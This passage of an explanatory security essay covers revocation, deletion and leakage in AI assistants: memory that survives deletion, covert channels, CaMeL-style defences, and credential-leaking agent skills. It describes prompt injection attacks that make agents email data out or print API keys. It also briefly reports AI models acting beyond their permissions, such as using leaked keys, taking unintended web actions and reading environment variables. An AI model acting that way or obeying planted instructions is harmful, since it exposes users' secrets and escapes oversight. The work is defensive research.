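Within months, two groups had independently shown how to do it for much less, and they published together in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010). In a Sybil attack, one party joins a network under many identities. This yielded a lot of data on Vuze because the network kept up to 20 copies of each entry and sent copies to new computers as soon as they joined. An attacker could use an identity to collect the entries stored nearby, then move it to another part of the network after three minutes, reaching 160 places in eight hours.

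The simpler of their two programs ran on ten small rented servers. It collected 957 of 1,040 test shares and decrypted all 104 test messages, at a cost equivalent to $23,500 a year. They estimated that the more efficient program could recover 99 per cent of messages for $5,900 a year at Vanish's default setting, which required 7 of 10 shares to decrypt a message. Requiring 45 of 50 shares would raise the estimated cost to only about $9,000 a year.

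The number of messages an attacker can read rises steeply with the number of shares collected. If the attacker gets each share with probability *p*, and a message needs *k* of its *n* shares, then:

```
P(message readable) = sum, for i from k to n, of  C(n,i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
```

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i shares from n. If reading a message takes 7 of its 10 shares, an attacker who gets 92 per cent of all shares can read 99.4 per cent of the messages. If it takes 45 of 50, going from 86 to 93 per cent of the shares raises the proportion of readable messages from about 25 to about 90 per cent. Geambasu and colleagues had estimated the cost of reading 25 per cent, which made reading nearly everything seem much harder than it was. They had also assumed that 87,000 identities would have to stay connected all the time. Because each identity can move around, only 544 would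 need to be connected at a time.

The Vanish team accepted the result. According to the University of Washington project page, they worked with Vuze to reduce the copying and make it harder to run many identities, and built a prototype that split keys between two networks. Later University of Washington slides report an improvement of two orders of magnitude. If that means a hundred times the cost, the attack would have cost about $590,000 a year, still less than the original estimate. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that a public network of this kind could ever be secure enough, because Vuze's main users wanted their entries copied widely to avoid losing them.

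### What Carla can keep

Even a perfect version of Vanish would let Carla save the text while she could read it, as Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge. Ann has to trust Carla not to print the email, because no system of this kind could protect against a reader who chooses to keep it.

While the email is encrypted, reading it depends on shares stored elsewhere, much as using a credential depends on its issuer. Once the text is on Carla's screen, she no longer needs the shares. Vanish could therefore help with copies that nobody had opened before the shares expired, such as the email provider's backups. It suits a recipient whom Wolchok and colleagues call "trustworthy, but lazy," someone who would delete the email if asked but won't get round to it. It would not help Alice with Bob, who has already read her documents and may want to keep them.

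They also worried that Vanish could leave people worse off. Someone who expects a message to disappear may write things they would otherwise have left out, or may not bother to delete it.

### Private repositories in Copilot

In August 2024 the security company Lasso saw a claim that ChatGPT was revealing the contents of private GitHub repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the repository in question had once been public and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed it. One of Lasso's own repositories had also been public briefly by mistake and was no longer accessible to outsiders on GitHub. ChatGPT's answers sometimes indicated that it existed but included none of its contents, whereas Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, returned real data from when the repository was public.

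Lasso then looked for other cases, using a public log of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024. It kept those that GitHub no longer showed and searched for their pages in Bing's cache, a store of saved copies of web pages. It retrieved data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft.

These figures measure what was in Bing's cache, and Lasso doesn't report asking Copilot about every repository. They also include some repositories that had been deleted rather than made private, because GitHub gives the same error for both. The cached pages contained more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets. Lasso told the affected organisations to revoke or rotate them, which would make the cached secrets harmless but would not protect the source code cached with them.

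Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024. By its account, Microsoft rated the problem as low severity but removed the links to cached pages from Bing's search results and closed the site that served them. Lasso's research post says this took two weeks, while its press release dates it to January 2025. Copilot could still access the cached pages, although people no longer could. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, Lasso asked Copilot about a hacking tool that had been removed from GitHub during legal action by Microsoft, and Copilot returned the code of one of the tool's files.

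Microsoft had blocked one way of accessing the cached data but had not deleted it. The owners had also blocked only one way when they made their repositories private, because that setting controlled access on GitHub and did not affect Bing's copy. Microsoft controlled that copy and could have deleted it, but neither Microsoft nor GitHub could delete the copies people had downloaded while the repositories were public.

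### What assistants keep after deletion

Assistants also make their own copies. Many save facts about their users, summarize past conversations and search old chats for useful details. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is the best study of what commercial assistants retain. It tests what happens when users delete their own data. This differs slightly from withdrawing a permission, but in both cases the assistant must stop using something it was told.

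Jarin and colleagues invented two people, each with about 83 personal details, from home address to medical history. They chose unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026 they used free accounts to give these details to five assistants, either in ordinary conversation or in pasted text containing phrases like "remember this." They then deleted all the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours for the deletion to take effect, and asked for the details again. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the right detail.

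| Assistant | Direct questions, after ordinary chats | Direct questions, after pasted text | Average, including indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Replika | 13.4 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| Copilot | 23.8 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

The details that survived included illnesses, drug use and a person's sexual orientation. Copilot's results are odd because the same deletion procedure worked far better after pasted text than after ordinary chats. The test used only two invented people, so one deletion that failed or took longer than 48 hours could account for much of the difference. The differences between assistants are therefore less certain than the general finding that deletion was incomplete.

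Users would also have had trouble checking for themselves. Before the full deletion, the assistants, when asked directly, revealed many details missing from the memory lists they showed users. After ordinary chats, Gemini and Copilot showed no saved details, though both had stored some.

The companies don't publish enough about their systems to explain why details survive. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, reproduced one likely cause in a memory they built. They gave an agent a secret, had the system write a summary, and deleted the original message. A second agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret. One question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second, so guessing can't explain the result. The summary repeated the messages word for word, which made recovery easy. But when the memory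 contained only the separate parts of a secret and a rule for combining them, three models still reconstructed it in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

Deleting the summaries as well may not be enough, because other messages can reveal the same fact. Someone might delete the message in which they said they were pregnant but leave several questions about prenatal vitamins. *MemCut* (2026) tested this kind of inference and found that 85 to 99 per cent of the facts were still recoverable after the system had deleted the messages that disclosed them and everything derived from those messages. When a language model also chose related messages to delete, the figure fell to between 39 and 76 per cent.

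Some memory systems keep withdrawn facts on purpose and mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems with outdated policies and found that none enforced the mark by default, so agents received the old policies and acted on them. *GateMem* (2026) is closer to Alice's problem. Its 91 simulated episodes take place in hospitals, offices, schools and homes, where several people share one assistant and their permissions change over time. No method it tested was useful to authorised people while also reliably refusing everyone else and forgetting what it was told to.

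If a company has trained a model on the data, there may be no separate record to delete. In draft guidance that Jarin and colleagues quote, Britain's data protection regulator warns that erasing the data may require retraining the model or deleting it.

### Destroying the keys to derived copies

Encrypting stored copies and later destroying the key is an old method of deletion, and it works on backups that nobody can conveniently find. An agent's memory complicates it because the model keeps writing new text based on the old. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, designed a system called Linera to deal with this. In their example, Alice tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant summarises the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. Linera encrypts all three with related keys:

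```
key(message)  =  computed from a master secret
key(summary)  =  hash of key(message), the keys of everything else
                 the model saw, and a value unique to the summary
key(profile)  =  hash of key(summary), and so on in the same way
```

When Alice asks the assistant to forget the message, Linera changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce the message's key but can still produce every other key. Without the message's key, nobody can compute the summary's key, and without the summary's key, nobody can compute the profile's. The system doesn't have to find the copies or check whether they contain the door code.

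Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a model write memories from the conversations. They then asked for the secrets to be forgotten and gave an attacker every stored file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera. When each memory had its own unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied them into other memories.

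Linera also destroys memories that never contained the secret, if the secret was in the model's input when it wrote them. When a user forgets a random fraction *p* of messages, a memory based on *f* messages survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the probability is 96 per cent for a memory based on four messages and 16 per cent for one based on 180. In the experiment, forgetting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 73 per cent of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8 per cent when it worked from four messages at a time. Having the model rewrite the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers.

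Linera's security also depends on no copy of the old master secret surviving. Someone who backed it up before the request could still decrypt everything. Vanish did not need any one party to destroy a key, but its security depended on a million strangers' computers not recording keys.

Linera also cannot erase what the model learned in training, the same fact repeated in another message, or text that left the system before the request. Agents can easily send text out. When Jarin and colleagues used prompts designed to make Gemini include stored details in emails, it sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside address at least once. Destroying a key afterwards would not remove those details from the recipient's inbox.

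### Lending answers instead of documents

Alice has the most control before she shares anything. If Bob needs to know how many newsletter subscribers live in each city, she can keep the list of names to herself and give him access, through the membrane, to an object that returns only those counts. He will keep the counts after she revokes his access, but he will never have had the names.

Alice also has to limit what Bob can ask. Enough narrow questions can reveal a whole document, just as 240 yes-or-no answers revealed a 40-character key. Even a total can reveal one person's data if only one subscriber lives in a particular village. Alice could refuse to report totals for groups below a certain size, but Bob might get round this by asking for the county's total with and without the village and subtracting. She would have to check each new question against the answers he already has, because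 she can't take those back.

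## Paths the wrapper never sees: side channels and the CaMeL agent design

Limits on Bob's questions help only if the answers are all he learns. Counting subscribers takes time, so he may infer from a longer wait that a city has many of them, even when Alice refuses to give the total. If his program runs on the same computer as the file store, it can also detect when the store is busy, even after she has revoked the membrane. No message carries this information, so the membrane cannot block it.

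*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem of a customer who runs somebody else's program, such as a tax calculator, on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that the owner can read, which Lampson called a storage channel. Some storage channels are hard to recognise. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another has it open, a program can signal a one or a zero by opening the file or leaving it closed.

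Other leaks use something that the owner has to receive, such as the bill. By choosing the exact amount, the program can send a few bits of the customer's data along with it. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and kept the word "covert" for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all. For example, a program can switch between calculating and using the disk, and another program can detect the effect on the computer's speed. (People often say "side channel" when such a leak is accidental.)

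A program that could call no other program would have few ways to leak information but would be nearly useless. Lampson instead required that any program it calls be either trusted or confined too. This rule spreads from program to program, much as a membrane spreads from object to object. It depends on a trusted operating system that blocks every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

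Miller addresses only what he calls "the overt subset of Lampson's problem." He compares this subset to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust, in the days before wireless. You could safely type in your finances because you could see that no wires came out of the box. In the analogy, the wires are references. A program that holds no references to the outside can't send a message there, but it can still make the computer run slower.

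### Ordinary paths that nobody wrapped

Some paths bypass a membrane without being covert, such as Bob's old bare reference to the reports folder. Another is a global variable, which any program in the system can reach by name. Carol, the file store, can leave a reference to herself there, and Bob can pick it up without going through the membrane. He may also be able to run a command shell or open network connections, a kind of ambient authority that many agent skills have. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

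Programmers create these paths on purpose, so Alice can look for them in the list of what Bob's program can use. They can also carry references, whereas a covert channel carries only bits. If Bob can't redeem saved references, a covert channel could leak Carol's secrets to him but would not let him call her. But the mail key, like the capability in Boebert's attack, works for whoever copies it, and even a slow channel can carry the key's 40 characters.

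To close the ordinary paths, Miller requires loader isolation. A loader is the part of a system that turns code into a running program. Alice gives it Bob's code and a list that connects the names in the code to references. If the code mentions `store`, it gets whatever she listed under that name. Loader isolation means the program starts with only the references on this list, and the loader gives Alice the only reference to the new program. She can keep Bob's program off the network by not listing the network.

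Magic names break this condition. A magic name is one that the loader itself connects to a source of authority, whatever Alice put on her list. E's loader supplies a few names, such as `true` and `throw`, but they give no authority. Java is less safe because Alice can't override the names of certain system classes, some of which give authority. Miller counts many Unix system calls as magic names, since they let a program affect things that nobody handed to it. The system calls in KeyKOS and EROS only let a program use references it already has.

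By the same reasoning, a machine instruction that reads the clock is a magic name if any program can execute it. Loader isolation can therefore withhold the clock, which makes timing leaks harder to exploit. The timing differences remain, though, and Bob may find another way to measure them.

### What researchers have proved about membranes

In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray tested membranes with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for rule violations. His model had a borrower on one side of a membrane and two objects on the other, and all three could do anything the capability rules allowed. The checker found no sequence of messages that gave the borrower a direct reference to either object. The result held both for a language where only one object acts at a time and for an operating system where everything runs at once.

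Revocation passed the test in the language and failed it in the operating system. Put in terms of Bob and the file store, the checker found this sequence:

1. Bob sends a message to the store through the membrane.
2. The membrane checks the switch, which is on.
3. Alice turns the switch off and gets confirmation.
4. The membrane forwards Bob's message.

The switch changes at once, but messages from Bob that the membrane has already checked can still get through. If one of them is an order to delete a folder, Alice loses the folder after the system has told her that Bob's access is over. The membrane blocks any message it checks after the switch is off. Alice could have the switch wait for the earlier messages to finish before it confirms, but she would then wait forever if a store never answered.

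Murray left data out of the model and assumed that any message might contain any data. His results therefore concern which objects can call one another and put no limit on what they can learn. To keep the search finite, he treated all the wrappers a membrane creates as a single object. He also did not model E's asynchronous messages.

*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, by Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, introduces OCPL, the logic in which researchers proved properties of the caretaker and the membrane. They checked all their proofs by computer. Their main theorem covers a program that shares some of its objects with untrusted code. One of their example programs keeps the number 2 in a private memory cell, gives untrusted code a function that reads the cell, and asserts that the cell still holds 2. By the theorem, no untrusted code can make the assertion fail if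 the program gives out only "low values," from which nobody can extract a direct reference to its private state.

Swasey and colleagues proved that a membrane can prevent tampering, but did not prove that it keeps secrets. Any number is a low value, including a private key. A program could give Alice's key to everyone and still satisfy the theorem, because reading the key does not corrupt the cell that holds it. Their programming language also has no instruction for reading a clock, so the proofs don't cover timing.

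### How CaMeL attaches labels to data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks the data that a membrane would let through unwrapped. It is a design for agents built on language models, meant to stop prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other text and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts of CaMeL fit together. One model, the planner, writes a short program to carry out the user's request. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

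Suppose Alice asks her agent to tell the newsletter's printer when the next issue will be ready. The printer's email address is somewhere in the notes. The planner might write:

```
notes   = read_file("newsletter notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the printer's address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body="The next issue will be ready on the 9th")
```

The planner writes all three lines before the agent opens the notes. If somebody has edited the notes to include an instruction to send out the subscriber list, the planner never reads it, and the quarantined model cannot send anything.

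The quarantined model could still return an attacker's address instead of the printer's, so the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The address comes from the notes, so it inherits their label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. One policy might block email to any address that came from a file strangers can edit. Another might block sending text from the notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them, which would stop the mail key from leaking by email.

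CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but the labels only describe values to the interpreter and don't grant access to anything. A label spreads to everything the program computes from the labelled value, much as a membrane's wrappers spread. Labels also stop at the edge of the system, so the recipient of an email gets the text without its label.

The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84 per cent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The drop in completed tasks can be much larger. *The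 LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks.

These attacks may also have been easier to stop than a real attacker's, because their writers chose them before CaMeL existed. Narisetty and colleagues recall that twelve earlier defences failed against attackers who knew how they worked. The reported attack success rate had been near zero for most of the twelve, but these attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. There is reason to expect CaMeL to do better, because its checks are ordinary code, which an attacker can't manipulate with words as they could a model. Progent, another defence of this type, held up when Narisetty and colleagues attacked it with knowledge of its design, but they tried only one kind of attack on one small model.

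The labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if Alice pastes a stranger's text into her request, the planner takes that text as her instructions.

### Leaks through a program's decisions

CaMeL's designers demonstrated side channels in their own system, and Narisetty and colleagues identify these channels as implicit flows. In an implicit flow, a program's decision depends on a secret, and somebody can observe the decision. Suppose a program emails a greeting only to subscribers who owe money. The greeting doesn't mention money, and the program never copies the account balance into it, but anyone who knows the rule and sees the email learns that the subscriber is in debt.

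If a program reaches a tool call only because of a secret, CaMeL's interpreter treats the call as depending on the secret and can refuse it. Garby and colleagues found two places where this tracking stops. The first is when a program either changes a variable or leaves it alone, depending on a secret. CaMeL adds the secret's label to the variable only if the program changes it. Otherwise the variable keeps its old label, even though its unchanged value reveals the decision. They trace this problem back to Fenton's early work on information flow.

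The second is outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, ordinary code that keeps no labels runs the agent again. Whether a policy blocked the plan can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but repeated runs can reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries labels along. A programmer can write the retry loop in the language itself, so the labels follow it too. They proved that hidden values can affect what an observer sees only by changing whether the program finishes, and checked the proof by computer. The interpreter in the proof is the same one that runs the agent. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

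The language also has an operation that marks untrusted data as trusted, because practical policies need exceptions. A reviewer can find each use of this operation in the program, and the operation does not weaken the protection of secrets. The theorem still allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes, and a guarantee about a program's results does not cover how long the program takes to produce them.

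### Agents that call other agents

A label can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first coordinated the work, the second read a database and the third sent messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database caused the third agent to email the summary to an outside address as well.

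Each agent had followed its own rules. The coordinator had put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, whose planner trusts instructions as if they came from a user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It resembles Carol's trick of sending a captp string through the membrane as text. In both cases, the protection ends when the receiver treats the data as more than data.

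The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter refuses any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels attached, and the receiving planner never sees the contents. In tests with five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no protection, so the attacks were too weak to compare the defences on that model.

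| Loss in completed tasks, in percentage points | Average of five models | Average of the two strongest |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent, compared with no protection | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Multi-CaMeL, in addition | 3.2 | 0.85 |

These losses come from a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and stronger models apparently anticipate more of what they might find. Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL on CaMeL's interpreter, so multi-CaMeL also misses the variable that a program leaves unchanged.

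### Agents that use a screen

Committing to a plan is harder for an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. With this protection, leading models kept up to 57 per cent of their normal performance.

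An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It is an implicit flow, but the decision lets untrusted data in instead of letting a secret out. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because they need tools with a definite meaning. `send_email` always sends an email, but a click may open a picture or confirm a payment.

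Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that steering worked in 65 of 74 tests against this design. Their own system, COBRA, checks the web requests that clicks produce rather than the clicks themselves. For each branch, a trusted model specifies in advance which sites the agent may contact and, where possible, which operations and values it may send. None of 199 attacks in their benchmark succeeded, and the agent kept 97 per cent of its usefulness. On four other benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

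COBRA's detailed checks require an approved description of what each website can do. Without one, COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. It doesn't cover on-screen actions that produce no web request, such as changes in a desktop program. Zingrillo and colleagues also note that checking each request can't show whether the agent was right to take that branch, or limit how often the agent repeats a permitted request.

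### What it costs to reduce covert channels

None of these systems stops Bob from noticing that the file store is busy. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs won't remove it.

Lampson proposed that the customer should determine everything the confined program puts into such a channel. For the bill, the customer works out the amount from published prices, and the program's owner can refuse the job if the amount is wrong. For the load on the computer, the operating system must make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, which might mean slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads. Lampson expected this to be demanding and suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry as a less demanding alternative.

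The trade-off is easy to calculate for timing. Suppose the file store takes up to a second to answer, with all times equally likely, and Carol can choose the time to send Bob a signal. If Bob can distinguish *n* different times, each answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so sending the 240-bit mail key takes at least 240 / log₂ *n* answers.

| When the answer leaves | Times Bob can distinguish | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed for the key | Average added delay |
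|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is ready, and Bob's clock counts milliseconds | 1,000 | 10.0 | 25 | None |
| At the next tenth of a second | 10 | 3.3 | 73 | 50 milliseconds |
| Always after a full second | 1 | 0 | The channel is closed | 500 milliseconds |

Making the timing of answers a hundred times coarser only triples the number Bob needs. Alice gets the same result if she leaves the answers alone and gives Bob a clock that counts tenths of a second, but he may find a better clock elsewhere. Fixed timing closes this channel, but every answer then takes as long as the slowest one.

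Lipner (1975) considered a more thorough remedy, which was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. He concluded that closing the covert channel would impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty," as quoted in lecture slides from Purdue University. According to the same slides, a virtual clock might not be enough, because users can also tell time outside the system.

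Alice could instead run Bob's program on a separate computer, where it can't observe the store's use of the processor or disk. According to slides from Portland State University (2007), shared resources are the root of the problem, and sharing them more efficiently increases the risk. A second computer reduces the sharing, but Alice has to pay for it even when it is idle.

Limiting a channel's capacity also works less well when the sender can choose what to send. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that two capable AI agents could use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact they have. A limit of a few bits per day would delay the theft of the mail key by weeks or months, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person has a particular illness.

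## Credentials in agent skills: a study of 17,022 packages

An agent skill can leak a key in one line of printed text, which is faster than leaking it through the timing of answers. A skill is a package of files that an agent built on a language model can use for a particular job, such as collecting data from websites or managing a calendar. It usually contains some scripts and a file of written instructions named SKILL.md. The harness puts the instructions into the model's context, and the model follows them and runs the scripts. Many of the scripts need credentials because they call outside services.

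*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of what happens to those credentials.

### From 17,022 skills to 520

On 12 February 2026, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace for open-source skills. It listed 170,226 skills. They sampled a tenth of them at random, then narrowed the sample in four steps.

| Step | Skills left |
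|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Keyword search | 8,679 |
| Closer analysis of text and code | 3,156 |
| Test runs in a sandbox | 1,427 |
| Manual review | 520 |

The keyword search looked for signs of credentials, such as the characters that begin many API keys. Many matches were harmless, since a sentence like "you will need an API key" only tells the user what to prepare. In written instructions, the researchers therefore kept a match only if the surrounding sentences also mentioned doing something with the credential, such as sending or storing it, or used phrases typical of prompt injection or of attempts to trick people into revealing secrets. In code, they kept a match if the script passed the credential directly to a function that prints, writes to a file or sends data over the network. This check could miss a script that first copied the credential into another variable.

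For the test runs, the researchers installed each remaining skill in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They put mock credentials where a skill normally finds real ones: in configuration files, in the arguments the skill asks for, and in environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts). Each mock credential had a marker unique to that skill, so the researchers could recognise it in printed output, saved files or network traffic.

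Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a hidden hostile instruction, such as a command in a web page for the agent to output the API key. A skill went to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones.

Three of the researchers then compared each skill's behaviour with its description. Of the 1,427 skills, 907 weren't leaking anything, because they sent keys to the services they were written for. The researchers judged 437 of the other 520 to be careless and 83 to be malicious. The 520 make up 3.1 per cent of the sample. If the share is the same across the marketplace, about 5,200 of its skills leak credentials, not counting those that the filters missed. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

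### Printed output

The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues between them, 337 of them in the malicious skills. The careless skills accounted for the other 1,371.

| How careless skills exposed credentials | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed them or included them in other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Contained them in source code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passed them in command lines or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
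| Left them in temporary files, command histories and similar places | 5 | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row. Printing accounts for 73 per cent of the careless issues, and most of the print statements were originally for debugging. One skill for Google's office applications printed the user's access token and refresh token in full. This output helps a developer confirm that a login has worked, but when an agent runs the script, the harness adds the output to the context and the model receives both tokens. Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that hostile text could then make the agent reveal them.

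The leaks in the first two rows put different people at risk. A printed token usually belongs to the person running the skill, while a token in the source code usually belongs to the developer, who has published it to everyone who downloads the skill. Chen and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the skills with credentials in their files showed signs of AI help in their development records, and they suggest that coding assistants are spreading the habit. They don't give the corresponding figure for skills without such credentials. If it were also 72 per cent, the finding would not be evidence that assistants are spreading the habit.

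The study also uses "leak" broadly, to cover any exposure of a credential that the skill neither declares nor needs, so a token printed into the context counts even if no attacker ever sees it. The 1,007 printing issues are opportunities for theft, and the study doesn't measure how many led to theft.

According to Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 skills leaked at run time "during normal execution." But their classification puts 237 skills in a group that leaked under attack and in at most one of the three ordinary runs, so only the other 283 can have leaked repeatedly with no attacker involved. The 466 must therefore include many skills that leaked in a single ordinary run, or only when they processed hostile content while performing their normal function.

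The remaining 54 had credentials in their files but did not leak them at run time. It is unclear how they reached the manual review, since the sandbox step was supposed to keep only skills that showed signs of a leak. Other skills with a key in their source code may have shown no such signs and been dropped, in which case 107 is too low.

### What a skill can reach

Many harnesses run skills directly on the user's computer, with all the harness's privileges. A skill can then read environment variables and the files where cloud services keep their keys, and connect to the internet, without anyone granting it that access. Chen and colleagues identify this as ambient authority.

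One malicious skill advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. Another hid code in its logo that collected the user's cookies and other stored browser data when the agent displayed the image. With the loader isolation that Miller describes, the weather skill would have started with only a connection to a weather service. It could not have read the credential file, because nobody would have given it access to that file.

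Careless skills do more damage for the same reason, since a script can print only what it can read. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that during a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

Scanning a skill's code before installing it can miss a leak, because in 397 of the 520 cases the leak depended on the written instructions and the code together, and either file can look harmless on its own. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function that forwards it to an address not mentioned in the instructions.

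### Deleted secrets and their copies

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which removed the 83 malicious ones. They state that developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases in which credentials were in the files. That could mean 98 of the 107 skills or 228 of the 249 issues, and they don't say which they counted.

Elsewhere they write that 107 repositories removed their credentials. If each affected skill has its own repository, 107 is all of them, which rules out the first reading. The second reading could still be right if every repository removed at least one secret and 21 secrets remained. Or they may have mistakenly given the number of affected skills instead of the number repaired.

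Deleting a credential from a repository does not rotate it, because the issuer doesn't learn of the deletion and continues to accept the credential. Git, the system that stores these repositories, normally keeps earlier versions of each file, so the credential may still be in the history. Chen and colleagues also found deleted credentials in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control. Deleting a credential from the original does not delete it from the forks.

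The researchers call the credentials in the forks "active" but don't report testing any of them with an issuer, or asking developers whether they had rotated their keys. Rotating the keys would have made the copies in the forks harmless, but only editing the files would have left those copies usable. Searching public code for working keys takes little effort, and AI models now do it too. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) covers six reports from OpenAI about its models' misbehaviour, which included using leaked keys.

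### Why agents that work in text are more exposed

Partitioned systems prevent Boebert's attack by keeping capabilities separate from data. A language model's context has no such partition, because the harness adds every tool result to it as text, whether it's a weather report or an access token.

In a mailing-list discussion that Karp (2026) started with *String processing errors*, Matt Rice remarked that anyone who sends capabilities to a model through a data channel is limited to password capabilities, which are random strings. Designers normally put a friendly interface in front of these strings so that people don't have to handle them, but Rice doubted that this would work for an AI.

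A harness can detect some credentials by their appearance. Chen and colleagues recommend removing recognisable ones from printed output before it enters the context. This would catch many API keys, because they often begin with characters that identify the issuer, but it would miss a password that looks like an ordinary word or a key that the script had already encoded. CaMeL's labels don't depend on what a credential looks like, but most agents run without anything like them.

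Once a token is in the context, it spreads. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list the places where copies end up: the conversation history, execution logs, memory and search stores, generated code, error messages, and messages between agents. Engineers built most of these to keep text and find it again later, which is the opposite of what a secret needs. (Kenney and colleagues work for a company that sells a product to prevent this, but their list matches what other researchers have found.)

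Messages between agents are the hardest of these copies to trace, because the recipient may belong to someone else. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found an open database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it contained 4,060 private conversations, some of which included OpenAI API keys shared in plain text. People could pose as agents on the site, so nobody knows how many of the keys came from agents. Moltbook closed the database within hours, but this couldn't protect keys that someone had already read.

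An ordinary program sends tokens only where its code directs, but an agent decides what to do next by reading, and some of what it reads comes from strangers. In the 237 skills that leaked mainly under attack, a hostile sentence in the content was enough to cause a leak without any change to the skill or the credential. An agent with a command shell or an open internet connection can then send the token elsewhere, or use it at the issuer, without going through any wrapper.

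Each of these conditions exists elsewhere. Email carries keys as text, people obey fraudulent messages, and many programs have unrestricted internet access. An ordinary agent with skills combines them all and can use a key within seconds of reading it, with no person involved.

### One printed token, minute by minute

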